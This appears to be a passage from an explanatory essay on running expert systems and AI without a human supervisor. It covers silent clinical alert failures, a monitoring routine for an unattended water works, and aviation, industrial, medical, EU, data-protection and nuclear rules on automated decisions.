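Users quickly reported needless alerts, such as one recommending a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. But missing alerts went unnoticed for years, even though doctors used the system every day. The amiodarone failure was especially hard to notice because the rule applied only after a year on the drug, and patients who already had the old code continued to get alerts. A researcher discovered the failure by chance while demonstrating the system.

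The lead rule had acquired conditions on sex and smoking status with no values filled in, and the software treated these as false. A verification tool for finding rules that can never fire might have caught this. The hospital did not routinely retest rules that nobody had intended to edit. Its manual change log had no entry for the edit, and the automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

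These rules only gave advice, and the study did not measure harm. One patient could also trigger the same alert several times, so the number of patients affected was smaller than the number of alerts. Still, the study is strong evidence that people notice wrong actions far more readily than missing ones.

The problem also occurred outside Boston. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered the researchers' survey, 27 had experienced such malfunctions, and 24 had learned of some from users. Those who answered may not be typical. Wright, Ai and colleagues then collected 68 cases from 14 American sites for *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. In 37 cases the rule had been wrong from the start, and in the other 31 it had worked at first. Mistakes in building the rule caused 14 cases, mistakes in designing it caused 11, and new codes or terms caused 10. Users discovered 37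 of the 68 cases, and only 5 were found through testing.

The collection does not give overall detection times, but it notes that failed rules often stayed broken for a long time. At one hospital, someone had to switch on a flu vaccination reminder each season, and in two separate years that person was on leave. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later added nine cases involving how patients take a drug, such as by mouth or as a spray. The cases included both needless and missing alerts.

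A rule can become a nuisance even when neither it nor its data codes have changed. In April 2023, staff at the Mayo Clinic suddenly began to override far more of the alerts about isolating infectious patients. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found no error in the alert's logic. One of several likely causes was that the hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time.

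The Mayo team found the problem by counting overrides. No one overrides an unattended system or complains when it recommends a mammogram for a baby boy. Its owners would need other ways to find the noisy failures as well as the silent ones.

### A routine for running without a supervisor

The owners of an unattended water works could replace some of this feedback with the following routine.

1. **Log every decision.** The software should record the readings, the rules that fired, the version of the rules and the action, including decisions to do nothing. It should also record every edit automatically, since people forget to.
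2. **Watch for silence.** If a rule normally fires three times a day, independently each time, it will stay silent for a whole day about 5 percent of the time (e⁻³), but for two particular days in a row only 0.25 percent of the time. An alarm after two silent days would therefore rarely be false. At Brigham and Women's, the lead rule should have fired about 200 times a day, so this check could have exposed its complete silence within days.
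3. **Test the rules that rarely fire.** Counting is useless for a leak rule that may wait ten years for a leak. Staff need to create the condition on purpose, for example by releasing test gas at the sensor, and confirm that the vents open.
4. **Review a random sample.** Each month, an expert could examine 60 logged decisions, using fresh evidence such as laboratory tests of stored water samples. If 5 percent of decisions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is about 95 percent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If 1 percent are wrong, it is only 45 percent. The review can detect a serious decline, but it can't confirm a limit of 5 failures in 10,000.
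5. **Rerun all the test cases after every change.** This includes changes to sensors, codes and connected software, as well as edits to rules. Wright and colleagues recommend testing existing rules in the live system too, and having someone other than the rule's author do it. At a water works, tests in the live system must not send real orders to the chlorine valve.

Automatic checks still produce work for people. In a test on one hospital system's past data, statistical checks of firing rates detected 95 percent of known malfunctions, but only 29 percent of their warnings were genuine. Somebody has to investigate the false warnings too, and needs enough time to take each warning seriously.

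Before the system starts, the owners also need to write down what will bring a supervisor back. Sensible triggers would include a dangerous failure, an unexplained stop by the monitor, a failed test of the monitor, an incomplete log, and conditions outside those the owners approved. A change to the rules should also bring a supervisor back until all the tests have passed. Having a written list makes it harder to explain away a warning later, when sending someone to the site has become expensive.

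A trigger is useful only if someone can respond to it. If the last operator left three years ago, the works may have nobody who can run it by hand, and the owners would be relying on the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade. They could keep a small team in practice by having it run the works manually one night a month and rehearse rare faults in a simulator. If they can't do that, a serious trigger has to shut the works down, and the owners must find someone before the town's stored water runs out.

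## What regulators require before the supervisor may leave

Owners who can cover all of a supervisor's jobs may still need a regulator's permission to run the program unattended. How hard that permission is to get depends on the industry, and sometimes on whether the law classes the program as AI.

### Aviation

EASA is working on two AI documents, and only the less binding one covers expert systems. Both use the agency's scale, which began with three levels and now also has a Level 0 for background analysis.

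| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps someone notice things (1A) or choose (1B) | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Chooses and carries out actions, in support of the person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Can override it at any moment |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing |

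The first document is a concept paper, which sets out EASA's thinking before it makes rules. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on June 3, 2026, and accepted comments until August 12. The previous issue covered only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. The new one adds Level 3 and symbolic AI (logic- and knowledge-based systems).

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* outlines the draft's requirements for a knowledge-based system. Applicants would have to show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative, and that the system can handle situations its builders never gave it. EASA accepts that nobody can trace every inferred output to a written requirement. Applicants would instead define the operating conditions precisely and show that the system stays within them. They would also check the knowledge and the finished software in separate cycles.

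These objectives are sensible, but an applicant could struggle to meet them. For example, tools that look for missing rules would not detect that a waterworks has no pesticide sensor.

For Level 3, the draft proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the work of an alert human supervisor. Unlike a monitor with fixed limits, this system would have to recognize unfamiliar situations, which is probably the hardest part of the supervisor's job to automate.

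The draft would also let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system has a clear "net safety benefit", meaning that it makes flying safer overall. Garmin used similar reasoning to justify Autoland's lower reliability standard. But the draft rules out the reduction where a failure would be catastrophic, so a system like Autoland might not qualify.

The second document, NPA 2025-07, is a formal regulatory proposal that EASA published on November 10, 2025. It covers only Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend the framework to knowledge-based and hybrid systems later. The drone website 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* lists further exclusions, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning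 in service.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. The first proposal does not cover an expert system meant to fly an airliner unattended, because of both its technology and its level.

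EASA can already approve individual AI projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product. It has used them for AI that supports pilots and controllers. In October 2024, EASA did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050, "given the current state of AI technology". AI has improved enormously since then, so the technology may be ready much sooner, but approval could still be slow. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it opposes giving AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations.

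Drones are an exception. EU authorities can approve flights in which no remote pilot can intervene, but only in the more strictly regulated categories. The rules forbid such flights in the low-risk "open" category.

EASA does not count programs with hand-coded, traceable rules as knowledge-based AI. They go through ordinary software certification, an older route that is strict but allows even functions whose failure would be catastrophic. If the boiler-room controller were aircraft equipment, its four rules would have this established route when written as nested if-statements, but not when run by an inference engine. That distinction makes sense for the original rules, whose effect depended on the engine's settings, but not for the repaired ones.

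### Industrial plants

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 deals with AI mainly in one row, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", of a table of software design techniques. The standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at safety integrity level 1, and lists it as "not recommended" at levels 2, 3 and 4. Developers may still use it at those levels, but they have to explain why in their safety plan and get the assessor's agreement.

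The standard describes the technique as software that predicts and corrects faults flexibly while a plant is running, with rules that developers might derive from the specification. This sounds more like a 1980s expert system than a neural network. The unattended water works needed only level 1, so the row would not count against its rule base.

A fixed, fully traceable rule set probably falls outside the row. The standard recommends decision tables, most strongly at levels 3 and 4, and the boiler-room controller fits in an eight-row table, with one row for each combination of its three outside facts. A developer could hardly put thousands of interacting heuristics in such a table. An assessor might accept the code of such a rule base as ordinary software and still have no good evidence that the heuristics are right.

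A newer document, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), gives guidance on using AI in safety systems. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can use existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can find other methods to show that the system has the properties it needs.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

The boiler-room controller would fit Class I. A large heuristic rule base might belong in Class II, because its developers would need evidence about the knowledge in the rules as well as the code.

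The report also grades how much a safety function depends on AI. The highest usage level, A1, is for AI that can make decisions automatically within the safety function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by causing more demands on it. If the owners of the water works rely on the rule base to keep unsafe water from the town, the rule base is at A1. They could move it to level C by giving the whole safety function to separate equipment, but that equipment would then have to meet the target alone.

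TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It should eventually give assessors firmer criteria than one row in a table.

Regulators already allow some industrial equipment to run with only occasional checks. In Germany, suitably equipped steam boilers may run for up to 72 hours between checks. Their limiters shut off the heat if the water level or pressure goes out of range, and operators must test the equipment regularly. The permission depends on these simple devices, regardless of which software controls the boiler in normal operation.

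### Medical software in the United States

Software that only advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 sets four conditions:

1. The software does not analyze medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a patient monitor.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
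4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026 to be more lenient about programs that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Software for time-critical decisions remains a device because a clinician in an emergency has little time to review its reasoning, a worry Johnson also had about pilots.

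The same distinction applies to programs that use rules and programs that learn. MYCIN could explain its conclusions, which would help with the fourth condition. But meningitis can kill within hours, so the FDA might well treat MYCIN's advice on it as time-critical, even though a doctor makes the final decision.

Software that acts on a patient is a medical device, and the evidence for it must match its risk. In its 2023 guidance on devices that adjust treatment automatically, the FDA asks manufacturers to plan for lost sensor signals, provide a fallback and consider whether users will lose skill or attention. The agency does not require a clinician to approve every adjustment, and it has approved automated insulin pumps on this basis.

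The FDA has also let a machine-learning system make a diagnostic decision. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR to check photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a clinician having to interpret the images. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, but one with a negative result may see nobody until the next screening. The company had tested the program on 900 patients for this one task. A rule-based program could presumably be authorized the same way, but one like DXplain would need evidence on thousands of diseases.

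### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's definition generally covers rule bases that run on an inference engine, but may not cover a fixed decision tree. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the water supply and AI that authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the term "safety component". White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that software which only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as one if its failure creates no health or safety risk. The change would probably not exempt the water works, because a failure of its rule base could make people ill.

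Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The oversight should match the risk and the system's autonomy, and the Act does not require anyone to approve each action or watch a screen constantly. A remote operator who can stop the pumps would probably be enough for the water works. Assigning nobody would breach the duty, however reliable the system's rules were.

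The EU AI Act refers to oversight by "natural persons", which is a problem for EASA's delegated oversight because the overseer is a second machine. Aviation has some flexibility, because the Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft through EASA's own rules, which must take them into account. Even so, it is hard to see how a Level 3B system with no human involvement could meet the oversight duty as written.

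The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards were late.

| Kind of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for water supply or benefits | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

According to Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, machinery now falls under its own regulation, and the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that regulation.

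Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) notes that if a model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the supplier can keep selling it without new obligations as long as the design does not change materially. Older systems for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. An owner might put off correcting an old rule base for fear of triggering the new duties. A small correction would probably not count as a material change, but a supplier that changed half its system's rules every year, as XCON's did, would have trouble claiming that the design had stayed the same.

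### Decisions about individuals

EU data-protection law limits some unattended decisions, whether or not the program is AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

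MiDAS would have fallen under this limit in Europe, even if its logic trees were too simple to count as AI. An agency could not have avoided the limit by having an employee click "approve", because European data-protection authorities require the reviewer to consider the relevant information and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Michigan employees who applied MiDAS's logic trees to its data would probably not have met that standard.

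In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The supplier of a recommendation may therefore be responsible for a decision that somebody else formally makes.

These limits do not prevent wrong rules. A legislature can authorize automatic decisions, and a right to human review helps only people who know to ask for it. Most of the people MiDAS accused never appealed. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when the AI amendment took effect in July 2026.

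### Small nuclear reactors

Some companies want to build microreactors that run for years in remote places with few or no staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote its traditional rules for large plants, and those rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. In a 2020 policy paper on microreactors, NRC staff identified autonomous and remote operation as a question the rules had not settled.

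In 2021 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a plan for a smaller crew, with three operators running up to 12 NuScale reactors from one control room. A 2024 draft rule for advanced reactors would create a simpler license for operators of plants whose safety does not depend on human action. The license would require less training and testing, but a person would still be responsible for the reactor.

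The NRC's 2023 AI plan has a scale similar to EASA's. At its top level, software runs a plant without relying on human intervention or oversight. The scale helps the agency prepare for applications but does not authorize anyone to operate at that level. In May 2025, a presidential order required the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, including those for microreactors, so staffing requirements may change quickly.

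Reactors already have systems that can shut them down without an operator. The NRC can accept this because the logic is narrow and the reactor has a well-defined shutdown state, although the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. A program that diagnosed unfamiliar faults and decided how to keep the reactor running would be much harder to approve. A microreactor that can cool itself without pumps or people might not need such a program, since it could shut down until someone fixed the fault.

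### What the rules allow in late 2026

The table groups these uses by how much human involvement the rules or the approved designs assume.

| Position | Examples |
|---|---|
| Permitted with nobody supervising the decision | Plant shutdown logic, the brakes of driverless metros, routine computer operations |
| Permitted with a person available | Automated insulin pumps, ventilator control, steam boilers with periodic checks, high-risk AI in the EU once the new duties apply |
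| No general approval route | Level 3 AI in European airliners, US power reactors with no responsible operator |

In the first group, only uses like a metro's brakes, which have passed a demanding safety assessment, are evidence that a regulator has found unattended action safe. General Motors needed no regulator's permission to let Expert Operator delete stuck computer jobs on a weekend.

Not every unapproved system belongs in the third group. The FDA has an approval route for a program that would diagnose and treat patients by itself, but the developer would need far stronger evidence than exists for any broad diagnostic program. In aviation and nuclear power, even a developer with excellent evidence would first have to persuade the regulator to create a route or grant an exception.

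### Should rules get easier treatment than learning?

Some rules already favor hand-written logic. The EU's new machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning. It has no such requirement specific to expert systems.

There are good reasons to treat expert systems and learned systems differently. An inspector can read a rule, find out who wrote it and prove that it never starts the fans when their motor can spark. The rules also stay the same until someone edits them. A neural network has no such rules, and its behavior depends on its training data. EASA therefore asks developers of learned systems for evidence that a rule base may not need, such as numerical limits on how much worse the system may perform on new data than on its training data (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026)).

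But someone can read every rule and still not understand how thousands of them work together. Rushby and Crow could read every line of the astronaut's fault handler, but they needed experiments to find out why it worked. A rule base can also enter service without a test comparable to the one builders of learned systems usually run, which measures errors on data they held back. Mathematical proof can work for learned systems too. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

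The tolerable failure rate should therefore be the same for both, because unsafe water harms a town just as much when the mistake was in a readable rule. The evidence required can reasonably differ. An assessor who can check every combination of inputs, as in the boiler room, doesn't need thousands of random trials to show that the logic follows its specification. A rule base that diagnoses unfamiliar faults needs the same realistic testing as a neural network doing that job. If regulators instead go by what a system is called, a manufacturer could get an easier assessment by rewriting a large rule base as thousands of nested if-statements, even though the program would make the same mistakes.
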